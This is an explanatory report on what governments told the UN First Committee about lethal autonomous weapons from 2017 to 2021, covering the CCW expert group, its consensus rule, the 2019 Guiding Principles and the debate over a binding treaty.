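# UN First Committee statements on autonomous weapons, 2017 to 2021

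## The First Committee, the weapons convention and the record of what was said

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Between 2017 and 2021, governments discussed what to do about them in two places. The detailed talks took place in Geneva, in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. Each October in New York, many of the same governments commented on those talks in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and international security. Many of these speeches focused on the difference in how the two forums make decisions. The First Committee can settle a question by vote, while the CCW works by consensus, so one objecting party can block a decision.

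### Terms

States have never agreed on a definition of LAWS. Norway told the First Committee in October 2017 that the debate concerned weapons which, once activated, might "select and engage targets without further human intervention". Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign against such weapons, describes them slightly differently in *Outreach at the UN in New York*, its page of extracts from that year's speeches, as weapons that would select and fire on targets "without meaningful human control". A weapon can fit the first description but not the second. For example, a crew may confine a ship's defensive gun to a small area and a few minutes, then leave it to pick out incoming missiles. The gun selects its targets without further intervention, but many people would call it well controlled. Ireland asked in 2017 for the GGE to develop a working definition, and Peru was still calling for one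 three years later, according to Stop Killer Robots' *75th UN Assembly* (2020).

Many states use the phrase *meaningful human control* for the human role that must remain in selecting and attacking targets, but its meaning is not settled. In the speeches collected in Stop Killer Robots' *Concern & support at First Committee* (2015), the Netherlands and Israel both wanted more work on what it meant. Supporters of a treaty still base their proposals on it. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), most of them want a ban on systems that by their nature operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and rules to keep all other autonomous weapons under such control.

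A *legally binding instrument* is a treaty, either a standalone one or a new CCW protocol. States that join must obey it. The main alternatives proposed were a political declaration and a code of conduct, which set out shared principles or good practice without creating legal duties.

### Two forums with different rules

All 193 UN members sit in the First Committee, and a majority can pass a resolution there even if powerful states oppose it. In November 2020 the committee adopted a resolution on the treaty banning nuclear weapons by 118 votes to 43, with 13 abstentions. The roll call in the United Nations' *General and complete disarmament* (2020) shows that all nine nuclear-armed states voted against it. Such resolutions are non-binding recommendations, but the General Assembly can also open treaty negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the nuclear ban treaty.

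The CCW has fewer members than the First Committee. Reaching Critical Will's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*, a reference page by the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, dates its adoption to 1980. At the end of 2016 it had 123 members, called High Contracting Parties, according to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). The convention is a framework, and its bans and restrictions are in protocols on subjects such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties must first adopt the text of a new protocol by consensus. States then accept it one by one, and it enters into force six months after the twentieth acceptance. Acceptance is optional, and only 91 states had joined the protocol on explosive remnants of war by 2016. A party that dislikes a proposed protocol can therefore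 decline to join it, or use the consensus rule to block its adoption altogether.

The argument for the rule is that a treaty on LAWS would achieve little without the states able to build them. Ireland made a version of this argument in 2020, calling it "crucial" that those most likely to develop the weapons take a meaningful part in the talks. Pakistan's ambassador, Farukh Amil, said the convention's strength lay in balancing humanitarian concerns with the parties' security needs, according to the verbatim record in the United Nations' *First Committee 17th meeting* (2017). The objection to the rule is that the states with the most to lose from a ban can hold up the talks for as long as they like.

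The First Committee and the CCW differ in membership as well as voting. About seventy UN members were not parties to the CCW in 2017. Some of them still spoke about LAWS in New York, including Egypt, which had signed the convention without ratifying it, and Myanmar, which had attended the 2016 conference as an observer. The statement of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, reflects this division. Indonesia, which was not a party to the CCW, delivered it on 18 October 2017. The whole movement held that LAWS raised ethical, legal, moral and technical questions, but only "NAM States parties to the CCW" supported the creation of the expert group.

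### The expert group and its first mandate

The CCW parties began with three informal meetings of experts, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Even these meetings worked by consensus. When the parties authorised the third, they provided that the experts "may agree by consensus on recommendations for further work", according to the Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka (2015), whose ambassador chaired the session. The experts agreed on recommendations, which went to the Fifth Review Conference, held in Geneva from 12 to 16 December 2016. Review Conferences take place every five years and set the programme of work.

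The conference's first decision established the GGE. It gave the group a modest mandate of ten days of meetings in 2017 under Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India, and a report to the parties that November, in line with the experts' recommendations. The decision describes the group as "open-ended", which in UN usage means that any interested state may attend, not that the group could continue indefinitely. Any work after 2017 needed a new decision, again by consensus.

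France, which had first proposed the subject in 2013, told the First Committee that the group had "a discussion mandate". The label is accurate because the parties had instructed the experts to study questions about emerging technology, not to draft a treaty text, which would have required a negotiating mandate. Reaching Critical Will's *States agree to a formal process on autonomous weapons* (2016) likewise described the outcome as a formal process "to discuss" the weapons, reached after "a frustrating week in Geneva". Much of the later argument in New York was about whether, and when, to replace the discussion mandate with a negotiating one.

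### The October session

A normal session of the First Committee has three phases. In the general debate, delegations cover subjects from nuclear weapons to outer space, and may give LAWS a paragraph or a single sentence. The thematic debate then goes subject by subject, and governments usually say most about the CCW in the part on conventional weapons. Finally, the committee acts on draft resolutions. In 2021 the general debate ran from 4 to 12 October, the thematic debate from 13 to 18 October, and action on drafts from 27 October to 5 November, according to the United Nations' *General and complete disarmament* (2021). There was no thematic debate in 2020 because of the pandemic, so delegations had one formal round of speeches instead of two.

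Many governments also speak through groups. In 2017 the European Union, the Non-Aligned Movement and the five Nordic countries all raised lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Finland, speaking for the Nordic group, said that in matters of life and death "the ultimate responsibility" should always lie with people. Group statements are negotiated, so they tend to stay close to what every member can accept. A government that wants to go further has to make its own statement, and one that is content with the group's wording may stay silent.

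In most years, the GGE had done much of its work by the time the First Committee met in October, and the CCW parties decided what it should do next in November or December. Speakers could therefore judge the group's last report and press for its next mandate in the same speech. The exception was 2017, when the CCW cancelled the GGE's opening session for lack of money. The group first met from 13 to 17 November, after the speeches were over, and the parties gathered on 22 November.

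### The annual resolution on the convention

The First Committee adopted a text on the CCW every year. Pakistan submitted the 2017 draft as president of the Fifth Review Conference. Amil called it the "traditional" resolution and said Pakistan had consulted widely to bring all the parties on board. Both the committee and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2017* (2017). The United Kingdom, whose ambassador had chaired the CCW parties' meeting the previous November, was the main sponsor in 2018. That year's text was also adopted without a vote, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *First Committee Resolutions and Decisions Database*. United Nations press summaries for 2019, 2020 and 2021 show that the committee adopted those years' texts without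 a vote as well.

The wording on LAWS has little substance. In the 2020 text, the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2020), the Assembly recalled the decision to create the GGE, noted that the pandemic had disrupted its sessions, welcomed the parties' 2019 decisions about it and took note of its 2019 report. The Assembly did not ask for a treaty or a negotiating mandate. The closest it came was a general reminder that CCW conferences may examine additional protocols on weapons that the existing ones don't cover. The text was also a year behind, because the committee normally acts on its drafts in early November, before the CCW parties have met, and so can only welcome the previous year's decisions.

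The committee's rules did not require this caution. In 2018 the committee sent 68 drafts to the Assembly and approved only 26 of them without a vote, according to a United Nations press summary. By choosing consensus, the sponsors of the CCW resolution in effect adopted the Geneva rule, since any state that could have blocked a sentence in the CCW could threaten to break the consensus on it in the committee. The committee adopted its first separate resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, by 164 votes to 5, according to *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. From 2017 to 2021, the division over a treaty therefore appeared in the speeches but not in the committee's annual text on the convention.

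### The sources for the speeches

The best source is the UN's verbatim record, which gives each speech in full, either in the original English or in translation. Delegations may submit corrections. The record is good evidence of what a speaker said, but the speaker may be wrong. In the record of 18 October 2017, for instance, Amil dates the Fifth Review Conference to 8 to 12 December 2016, several days too early. Fewer records are available from Geneva, where the 2016 conference decided to continue keeping summary records only for the final sessions of Review Conferences and of the parties' annual meetings. The New York speech is therefore often the easiest official statement to find of a government's position in a given year.

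UN press officers also publish a summary of each meeting, usually the same day. These summaries are useful for vote results, but they are unofficial and paraphrase the speakers. They may therefore omit a phrase such as "legally binding", which can matter a great deal in this debate.

The third source is the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (now Stop Killer Robots), a coalition of non-governmental organisations that advocates a ban. Its staff extracted the passages on autonomous weapons from each year's statements and counted the states that had raised the subject. The extracts save much searching, but their quality varies. Some are official translations, some come from Google Translate, and a few are another organisation's notes. In the 2017 collection, Costa Rica appears to expect discussions on "105 challenges", almost certainly because a scanner misread the Spanish word *los* as a number.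 The campaign's interest in the outcome is a reason to check its commentary against the speeches, but the extracts include many statements unfavourable to its cause.

### What the yearly count can show

| Session | States raising the subject, by the campaign's count |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 16 |
| 2014 | 23 |
| 2015 | 32 |
| 2016 | 36 |
| 2017 | 34 |
| 2018 | 49 |
| 2019 | 42 |
| 2020 | 37 |

The figures come from the campaign's 2020 page and are less reliable than they appear. Its 2017 page gives 35 for 2013, more than double the number in the table, but the 2015 page, written closest to the event, gives 16, so 35 is probably an error. The 2020 page gives a total of 37 states but lists 38. The total for 2017 was "at least 34" as of 24 October, while the session was still under way, and the campaign later repeated it without the qualification.

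Group statements cause a larger distortion, because the campaign lists groups separately and does not credit their members. Austria, Brazil and Chile are all missing from the 2017 list, although the European Union, which includes Austria, and the Non-Aligned Movement, which includes Chile, both raised LAWS that year. Brazil belongs to neither group. The campaign records Iceland as first speaking on the issue at the General Assembly in 2020, but Finland had already spoken on Iceland's behalf in 2017. A low count may therefore mean that governments had lost interest, or only that they were content to let a group speak for them. The lack of a thematic debate in 2020 probably also lowered that year's count.

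Most importantly, the total counts every state that mentioned the subject, whether or not it supported a treaty. The 34 states of 2017 include Cuba and Pakistan, which wanted a prohibition, and Russia, which warned against "attempts to impose preventive limitations or prohibitions". Poland is on the 2020 list for a passage on emerging technologies in which it doubted that legally binding instruments would provide "adequate solutions". The total also doesn't show which states have dropped off the list. Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are on the 2017 list but not the 2020 list.

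## 2017 and 2018: from a delayed start to the first proposal to negotiate

When the First Committee met in October 2017, the GGE had not yet met because the CCW was short of money. Each party owes an assessed share of the cost of CCW meetings, and some were years behind on their payments. The CCW cancelled the session planned for August 2017, which cut the group's time that year from ten days to five. By October 2018, the group had met three times, and Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed negotiating a treaty. The First Committee speeches that month were mostly about whether to negotiate one.

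### The unpaid contributions

The funding problem predated the GGE. Farukh Amil of Pakistan told the committee on 18 October 2017 that arrears had put the 2016 Review Conference "at serious risk of being postponed". The conference went ahead only after drastic cost-cutting, and the shortage was now becoming more acute, according to the United Nations verbatim record. Expert meetings on two of the existing protocols were cancelled along with the GGE session.

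Governments that agreed on little else about LAWS regretted the delay. The United States was "deeply disappointed" at losing half the GGE's days and a round of talks on improvised explosive devices. The Netherlands said on 3 October that the debate "should not suffer from more delays", in an extract collected by Stop Killer Robots. Two weeks later the Dutch delegate suggested collecting contributions more efficiently, discouraging non-payment and making meetings cheaper. Switzerland thought the lost week was a reason to aim for concrete results in November, above all on a working definition and on how existing law applies to autonomous weapons. Japan complained of states that failed to pay "year after year", and the United Kingdom pointed out that it had paid, but none of the five governments named the states that owed money.

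Amandeep Singh Gill of India, who chaired the GGE, told the committee on 9 October that three things were essential: "a continued substantive mandate, adequate financial resources and the participation of all stakeholders". The mandate was urgent because the GGE would have ended after a single week unless the parties decided in November to continue it.

### Positions before the first meeting

Cuba asked for a protocol prohibiting the weapons "before they begin to be produced and deployed on a large scale", according to the United Nations' *First Committee 18th meeting* (2017). It also wanted regulations on weapons with "a certain degree of autonomy". Most treaty supporters later settled on a similar combination of a ban on some systems and rules for the rest.

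Pakistan made the fullest case for a ban, in a text that Stop Killer Robots dates to 23 October. It argued that handing life-and-death decisions to machines is inherently unethical, that the weapons would lower the threshold for going to war, and that terrorists would probably obtain them. Pakistan wanted a pre-emptive prohibition, and an immediate moratorium on production by states already developing them. In a speech on conventional weapons three days earlier, Ambassador Amil said none of this and only called the issue "very important". Pakistan was also willing to take the subject to the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva body, but that forum works by consensus too.

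Other governments favoured new rules without saying whether they should amount to a ban. Argentina called the CCW "the most appropriate framework to negotiate new instruments" on weapons such as LAWS, according to the United Nations' *First Committee 19th meeting* (2017). Mexico's delegate instead described the General Assembly as "the ideal forum to chart the way". The delegate spoke of artificial intelligence in the arms industry but did not name LAWS, which may be why the campaign's list for 2017 omits Mexico.

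Germany wanted the GGE to discuss "policy-guidelines and best-practices" that would keep future weapons within international law. The European Union's written statement has a similar sentence, but the EU delegate did not read it out. In the spoken version, the delegate asked for discussion of a working definition and of compliance with the laws of war, "taking into account that such fully autonomous systems do not exist at the moment".

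The United Kingdom went further, saying it believed that LAWS "do not and may never exist" and that, under the British definition, any such system would break international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war. The claim depends heavily on the definition. Norway's description would cover a ship's missile-defence gun, which navies already have, so the British statement can be true only of a much narrower class of machine. A ban based on such a narrow definition would not cover most of the weapons that worried other governments.

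Russia objected on timing as well as substance. In its written statement, it called LAWS "quite a premature topic" and asked for "phased advancement", with no attempt to speed up the work and no preventive bans. These words are not in the verbatim record because the Russian delegate, Mr. Yermakov, was short of time and referred members to the written text. In his spoken summary, he praised consensus-based mechanisms and criticised "unrealistic" bans in general, without mentioning LAWS. China said that states should respect the UN Charter and the laws of armed conflict "while using such weapon systems", a phrase that presupposes their use.

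Austria, Brazil and Chile would propose a treaty in 2018. Austria certainly raised the subject in 2017, although the campaign's list omits it. According to the United Nations record, its ambassador, Thomas Hajnoczi, told the committee on 18 October that action on emerging military technologies was "urgently needed" and regretted the "precious time" lost to the cancelled session. He did not ask for a treaty. Brazil spoke on conventional weapons on 23 October and called the CCW a useful framework for "current and future humanitarian challenges", but did not mention autonomous weapons. Chile did not speak on conventional weapons on either day. Brazil and Chile could still have raised autonomous weapons in the general debate.

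### The proposal of August 2018

The GGE finally met in November 2017, and the parties then gave it ten days for 2018, split between April and August. The campaign had asked for at least four weeks so that the group could do the preparatory work for a new protocol.

Governments judged the year's work differently. India called it a success because the group had adopted its report, including ten guiding principles, by consensus. El Salvador regretted that the CCW "could not reach substantial agreement". Both had a point, since the members had agreed on some general statements but not on a definition of LAWS or on what kind of document the talks should produce.

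At the August session, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the CCW parties give the GGE a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions of lethal autonomous weapons. These functions are selecting and attacking targets. Navigation, refuelling and take-off could be fully automatic without raising the same concern.

In New York, Brazil described the aim as a "legally binding positive obligation", according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN head calls for a ban* (2018), the source of the October 2018 extracts quoted below. A positive obligation is a duty to do something, in this case to keep people in control, whereas a ban on a class of weapon normally prohibits making, owning, selling or using it. The drafters of a ban must first define the class, which is fairly easy for anti-personnel mines but hard for autonomous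 weapons, because autonomy is a matter of degree and can change with a software update.

A duty of control applies to how people use a weapon, so they may meet it in one setting and breach it in another with the same weapon. A crew that runs the ship's gun briefly over a small area arguably controls it. That would be much harder to argue if the crew left the gun running for weeks beside a busy shipping lane. A ban on the gun would forbid both uses, while a duty of control could permit the first and forbid the second.

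This avoids part of the problem of definition, but the negotiators would still have to agree on what counts as control. Japan's speech that October shows that the question was unsettled. It distinguished a "technical approach", in which people exercise their influence when they design the weapon, from a "human approach", in which they take part directly in operating it, and called for the best combination of the two. A state that relied on good design could claim to have met the duty even if nobody was watching the weapon. Compliance would also be hard to check, because inspectors cannot easily see how much time an operator has to stop an attack.

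In practice the two approaches overlap, because the duty would rule out any weapon that no one could meaningfully control in any setting. Brazil made this explicit on 29 October, saying that the three countries wanted an obligation "to outlaw any weapon system that lacks human control". The campaign counted Austria among 26 states calling for a ban.

### What the three governments said in New York

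Austria made the strongest case. On 8 October, Hajnoczi acknowledged the progress in Geneva but said the GGE had not yet dealt sufficiently with the ethical, political and legal questions. He said governments had to act "before diplomacy is overtaken by facts", so Austria was proposing a legally binding instrument. Austria also held a side event with the campaign on 17 October, which delegates from Brazil, Ecuador, France, New Zealand and Portugal attended. Two days later, *The New York Times* quoted Hajnoczi's objection to delegating the decision to kill to a machine, which has no "measure of moral judgment or mercy".

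Brazil promoted the proposal twice, on 10 and 29 October, and named its partners both times. In the extracts, neither Austria nor Brazil used the word "meaningful". They may only have been short of speaking time, but the word mattered because states could widely agree on "human control" while disagreeing about how much control was enough and whether the law should require it. The European Union, Italy and Portugal all said that people must keep control of weapons, but none of them asked for a treaty.

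Chile was much more guarded. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from First Committee 2018* (2018) confirms that it spoke on 9 October. Chile linked autonomous weapons to human responsibility for the use of force, saw serious challenges to humanitarian law and human rights, and concluded that states should strengthen "a culture of responsibility and adherence to norms, rules and principles". It mentioned neither a treaty nor the August proposal. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots printed no other Chilean passage from that session. Chile may have said more in another speech, but the evidence that it still backed the proposal in October comes from Brazil.

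Several other governments wanted binding rules. Cuba, Ecuador, Guatemala, Mexico and Peru repeated their calls for a prohibition. El Salvador, speaking on the subject for the first time, hoped for a legally binding instrument that would allow control of the weapons. Pakistan had softened its wording since 2017. It mentioned "regulations and prohibitions" on 9 October, and by 29 October it was asking for a legally binding instrument "stipulating appropriate regulations".

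### The Franco-German alternative

Germany's position caused some confusion that autumn. At the opening of the General Assembly, its foreign minister asked for support for "our initiative to ban fully autonomous weapons". German officials then explained that the government was not pursuing a ban for the time being. Its proposal, made with France, was for a political declaration on the principle of human control over future lethal weapons.

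The two sponsors presented the idea differently. Germany told the First Committee on 9 October that the declaration would be "a first step", which left room for a treaty later. On 29 October, France spoke of negotiating a "non-legally binding political declaration" and was pleased by the support for it, but the extract from its speech mentions no further step.

Their supporters differed in the same way. Switzerland thought a declaration could set out key principles and guide later talks, "without preempting" a decision on what regulation might be appropriate. Italy wanted the GGE's mandate renewed so that it could work towards a declaration by consensus. Spain wanted to add a code of conduct, with measures for transparency and for exchanging information and good practice. (The campaign's extract from 16 October lacks the speaker's name, but its Spanish original and its place in the alphabetical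 list suggest that the speaker was Spain.) Portugal was also interested, according to the campaign.

The case for a declaration was that states could probably agree on one soon, since they could endorse a principle without a precise definition and no parliament would have to ratify the result. The campaign considered a declaration insufficient for the problems the weapons raised. It would put no legal duty on the states most likely to build them, and governments that disliked the idea of a treaty could cite it as proof that they had already acted. New Zealand was open to all the options and did not regard them as "mutually exclusive". They were compatible in principle, but a group with ten days a year could not have negotiated several texts at once.

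### Objections to a treaty

Finland said on 11 October that states should not ban LAWS before agreeing on the characteristics of such weapons. This is reasonable, since a government needs to know what it would be giving up. But agreement on a definition also required consensus, so any state that wanted no treaty could prevent one by never accepting a definition. Ireland argued that the lack of a working definition "should not hamper our efforts". Peru agreed with Finland that the weapons had to be defined first, but it considered this urgent and saw it as the start of a process that would end in prohibiting those outside human control.

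The United Kingdom opposed any legal instrument or ban that would "prejudice legitimate technological advances". This is hard to reconcile with its position the year before that LAWS did not exist and would be illegal anyway, since a treaty against them would then not have restricted British forces. The objection makes sense if the United Kingdom expected the treaty to define LAWS more broadly than it did and so cover systems it considered lawful. The Netherlands gave a reason why a government might want to protect such systems when it said that more autonomy could bring "humanitarian benefits" as well as risks.

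Russia still considered the issue of LAWS "extremely premature and speculative" on 30 October, although it had joined in adopting the consensus report two months earlier. The campaign marks its extract of the Russian statement as incomplete, so Russia may have given reasons that are missing from it. Israel argued more mildly that the weapons were a matter of "future potential technologies", that states needed to understand them better, and that the GGE should keep its discussion mandate. Canada thought the talks were already moving "at a reasonable pace". The campaign's page has a heading for the United States on 29 October but no text beneath it, so it doesn't show the American position.

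China's position is hard to classify. On 10 October it called for regulation of military technology through "new international rules and norms developed through negotiations". The passage was mainly about the danger of combining artificial intelligence with weapons of mass destruction, although the wording sounds close to the Austrian position. On 29 October China did mention LAWS, and said that states must develop international standards for military uses of artificial intelligence. It did not say that the standards should be binding, and it did not mention the proposal by Austria, Brazil and Chile in either extract.

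### Liechtenstein, the Secretary-General and the November decision

Liechtenstein addressed the consensus rule more directly than anyone else. On 15 October, in its first General Assembly statement on the subject, it called for new legal obligations to ensure "a human component" in the decisions of autonomous weapons. It argued that the "principled resistance of very few States" should not stop the large majority from setting new standards, and added that such resistance had not prevented them on many other disarmament questions.

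Those other questions are not identified in the extract, but they probably include anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. In both cases, governments dissatisfied with the CCW negotiated a ban outside it, without several major military powers. According to the United Nations record, Norway had told the committee in 2017 that states outside the two treaties also widely respected their norms, which is the best argument for going ahead without everyone. But Norway also reported that civilian casualties from improvised mines were rising and that some parties to conflicts still used cluster munitions. The precedent is weaker for autonomous weapons in one respect, because mines were cheap and old and many armies could do without them, whereas the states resisting a treaty on LAWS expected the technology to become more valuable.

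The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, moved towards supporting a ban during 2018. In May, in an agenda for disarmament, he offered to help states draw up new measures, possibly including "legally binding arrangements", to keep people in control of the use of force. In September he told the General Assembly that weapons able to select and attack targets on their own were "morally repugnant", a phrase that Ireland repeated in the First Committee. He explicitly called for a ban in early November, at a technology conference in Portugal, and repeated the call at the Paris Peace Forum on 11 November: "I call upon States to ban these weapons". By then the October speeches were over, but the CCW parties had yet to meet. The appeal gave treaty supporters a prominent ally, though a Secretary-General has no vote in the CCW and cannot override an objection there.

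The parties met in Geneva from 21 to 23 November 2018. They renewed the GGE for 2019 without a negotiating mandate, as Israel and the United Kingdom had asked in October, and cut its meeting time from ten days to seven. Under the consensus rule, either the United Kingdom or Russia could have blocked the negotiating mandate that Austria, Brazil and Chile wanted.

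## 2019 and 2020: the Guiding Principles and the dispute over what should follow

In August 2019 the GGE agreed on eleven non-binding Guiding Principles for its work on LAWS. The CCW parties endorsed them that November and gave the group two more years to recommend what should follow. In the First Committee, some governments treated the principles as a foundation, while others complained that six years of talks in Geneva had not led to treaty negotiations.

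### The content of the principles

Ten of the eleven Guiding Principles date from 2018, when the GGE called them "possible" guiding principles. In 2019 it dropped the word "possible" and added one more principle, according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, which reprints the full text. The GGE affirmed the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so a government could accept them and still argue for or against a treaty.

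The first principle is that international humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons, including LAWS. *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons, points out that no state had argued otherwise. Article 36 was more concerned that the principles leave out human rights law, which matters when forces use weapons outside the conduct of war. Under a related principle, states should consider how the new technology might help them uphold the law. The United States had pressed for this, arguing that more accurate targeting could spare civilians. Article 36 replied that commanders can already comply with the law, if necessary by not attacking.

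Three principles concern responsibility. People must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", and states must operate the weapons within a responsible chain of human command. States should also avoid anthropomorphising the technology. For example, it is misleading to say that a machine cannot apply the rule against excessive civilian harm, because the rule binds the people who order the attack. Article 36 raises a harder problem that the principles do not address. A commander might be formally accountable for an attack but not reasonably to blame for the result, because the armed forces had authorised a system with too much freedom of action.

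Another three principles cover review and security. States must determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances, as a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires. They should guard against hacking, theft by terrorists and proliferation, and assess and reduce risks from design to deployment. Austria objected in Geneva that each state conducts legal reviews at its own discretion, so the reviews do not produce international standards.

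Under the last two principles, policy measures should not hamper civilian progress in "intelligent autonomous technologies", and the CCW is "an appropriate framework" for the subject because it seeks to balance military necessity with humanitarian concerns. Article 36 thought the worry about civilian technology was implausible, since the CCW's ban on blinding lasers had not held back civilian lasers.

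### The addition on human-machine interaction

Under the principle added in 2019, human-machine interaction "should ensure" that any use of these weapons complies with international law. The interaction may take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life. States should consider the operational context and the weapon's characteristics when deciding how much interaction is needed.

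The 2018 list already made people responsible, but a state could try to meet that requirement by naming an officer to answer for whatever the weapon did. The addition connects what people do with the weapon to whether its use is lawful, but it does not specify how much they must do. Article 36 noted that "operational context" could mean a particular attack or merely use at sea. On the first reading, the crew of the ship's missile-defence gun would have to consider the traffic around them before switching it on. On the second, it might be enough that the designers had planned for use at sea.

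The vague wording was a compromise. Most states preferred the term "human control", but Australia and the United States objected that "control" could have different, even contradictory, meanings. The United States wanted "human judgement" instead. According to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, the GGE removed "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from the 2019 report at the United States' insistence, and Brazil and Costa Rica criticised the removal.

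### What the principles leave out

The principles do not define LAWS. The GGE generally agreed that autonomy is a spectrum, with no clear line between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons, but members disagreed on what else should distinguish LAWS. India suggested the ability to learn or to redefine a mission, which Costa Rica and Peru found too restrictive. Russia argued that autonomy was not a key characteristic, since many existing weapons had it.

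The Guiding Principles do not prohibit anything. A state must check whether its new weapon is lawful, but the principles do not name any type of weapon that would be unlawful.

The Guiding Principles also set no minimum degree of human control. In an October 2020 speech to the First Committee, collected by Stop Killer Robots, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed limits on the types of target and on where the weapons may operate, and requirements for people to supervise them and be able to switch them off. A standard with such rules could settle whether a crew may leave the ship's gun running for weeks beside a shipping lane, which each state can decide for itself under the Guiding Principles.

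### The decision of November 2019

Acheson (2019), in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control*, reports that the GGE's final session of 2019 ended at 03:08 on 22 August and calls the content of the group's report "disappointing". The group left the number of future meeting days for the parties to decide. Almost all states wanted thirty days over the next two years. Russia alone insisted on twenty, citing the CCW's poor finances. It also opposed extending the mandate from considering and clarifying a framework for LAWS to developing one, and said only the 2021 Review Conference could make that change.

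The parties met in Geneva from 13 to 15 November 2019. According to the United Nations' *Rapport final* (2019), they endorsed the principles and gave the GGE ten days in 2020 and between ten and twenty in 2021, if there was enough money. The GGE was to agree by consensus on recommendations for the "clarification, consideration and development of aspects of the normative and operational framework", and report to the Review Conference in 2021. Article 36's *Struggling for meaning at the CCW* (2019) ridiculed the layers of qualification in the mandate.

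Russia had largely got its way on the number of days but not on the word "development". Supporters of a treaty could now argue that the mandate covered drafting new rules. Opponents could answer that a "framework" did not have to be binding and that the GGE still had no instruction to negotiate.

### The Alliance for Multilateralism declaration

In September 2019, at the opening of the General Assembly, the foreign ministers of Germany and France invited other governments to sign a declaration on LAWS as part of the Alliance for Multilateralism, a Franco-German initiative. At least sixteen foreign ministers joined them, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *High-level concerns on killer robots at UN* (2019), which is also the source of the October 2019 extracts below. The declaration called for an "effective and comprehensive normative and operational framework" to be worked out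 in the GGE, and encouraged states to apply the eleven principles worldwide and expand them.

France and Germany had been proposing a political declaration since the GGE's early days. Article 36 argued that the Alliance text let them claim to have delivered one without adding anything to the principles. Some of their supporters evidently thought a declaration was still needed. In October, Italy still hoped that the GGE's next two years would lead to "a consensual political declaration", and Spain wanted both a declaration and a code of conduct. Liechtenstein, which wanted binding rules, welcomed the Alliance declaration as "important common ground".

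### October 2019: progress to build on

The parties had not yet endorsed the principles when the First Committee met, so speakers were commenting on a recommendation. On 10 October, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the principles "a step forward" but said more work remained to keep people in control of the use of force, according to the verbatim record in the United Nations' *First Committee, 3rd meeting* (2019).

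Estonia welcomed the principles and the two-year timetable. Finland called them "an excellent basis" for a practical outcome and wanted concrete results by 2021. Germany stressed that the GGE had for the first time recommended that the parties take action, although the action was to endorse the principles. Japan singled out the new principle for further work. It wanted the GGE to identify the factors that determine how much human involvement a weapon needs, which would begin to fill the largest gap in the text.

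The United Kingdom looked forward to the formal endorsement, and the United States urged the parties to continue the GGE's work through 2021. Neither suggested the work should end in new law. The United States wanted states to better understand the "potential risks and benefits" of autonomous functions for compliance with humanitarian law. In Geneva, the United States, Australia, Israel and Russia were among the states that considered existing law sufficient. For these governments, the principles could be close to a final result, since they mostly restated duties that states already had.

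### October 2019: the case for a treaty

Brazil said on 25 October that the GGE's report had "fallen short of our expectations" of a clear negotiating mandate. It warned that the "historical window" for regulation was "narrowing very quickly" as robotics, miniaturisation and artificial intelligence advanced. But Brazil did not propose leaving the CCW, and it hoped that future discussions would bring states closer to consensus, including on meaningful human control.

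Austria was less patient and called on 14 and 24 October for negotiations on a binding instrument to begin immediately. It now asked for "meaningful human control over selecting and engaging targets"; the word "meaningful" had been missing from its 2018 extracts. Austria also said that regulation was "in our shared security interest" and not only a moral duty. The security argument was better suited to persuading military powers, which might worry about rivals acquiring the same weapons.

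The Non-Aligned Movement had also changed its position. In 2017 its CCW members had only supported the creation of the GGE. By 24 October 2019 they had agreed on an "urgent need to pursue a legally binding instrument on LAWS". They also welcomed the consensus adoption of the GGE's report, so they did not see the principles as an obstacle to a treaty. Not every member shared the group's position. India asked in October only for recommendations based on the principles, and a year later it argued in Geneva that a binding instrument would be counterproductive.

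Namibia became the thirtieth state to call for a ban, by the campaign's count. It wanted a protocol prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons and separate regulations for weapons with some autonomy, such as military drones. Cuba had used much the same formula since 2017 and repeated it on the same day, so Namibia probably borrowed it.

### China's treaty and Russia's doubts

China said on 25 October that a binding instrument on "fully-autonomous lethal weapon systems" was necessary "to prevent automated killing by machines". The campaign included China among the states calling for a prohibition, but which weapons the instrument would cover depends on the meaning of "fully". If it means that nobody can intervene once the weapon is running, the ship's gun would be exempt as long as someone could switch it off. If it means that the machine sets its own objectives, few, if any, existing weapons would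 qualify.

China described LAWS as "a concept of future weapons yet non-existent". A treaty on that basis would not require China to give up anything it already had. Like Finland in 2018, China also wanted states to agree first on the definition and scope of LAWS, a condition that any party could use to delay a treaty. But China accepted that a new treaty was needed, which the United States did not.

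Russia was sceptical of "accelerated consideration" of LAWS and especially of any decisions. It argued that there were no working models of such systems, that states could not agree on their basic characteristics, and that their views were too far apart. The first argument depends on Russia's position in Geneva that the GGE should discuss future weapons with advanced artificial intelligence and leave aside existing weapons with a high degree of autonomy. Russia still supported continued talks in the GGE.

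### Whether to stay in the CCW

Finland called the GGE "the only game in town" and wanted a framework adopted by consensus. It argued that only an outcome every party could accept was worth having, and that "patience and flexibility" could produce one.

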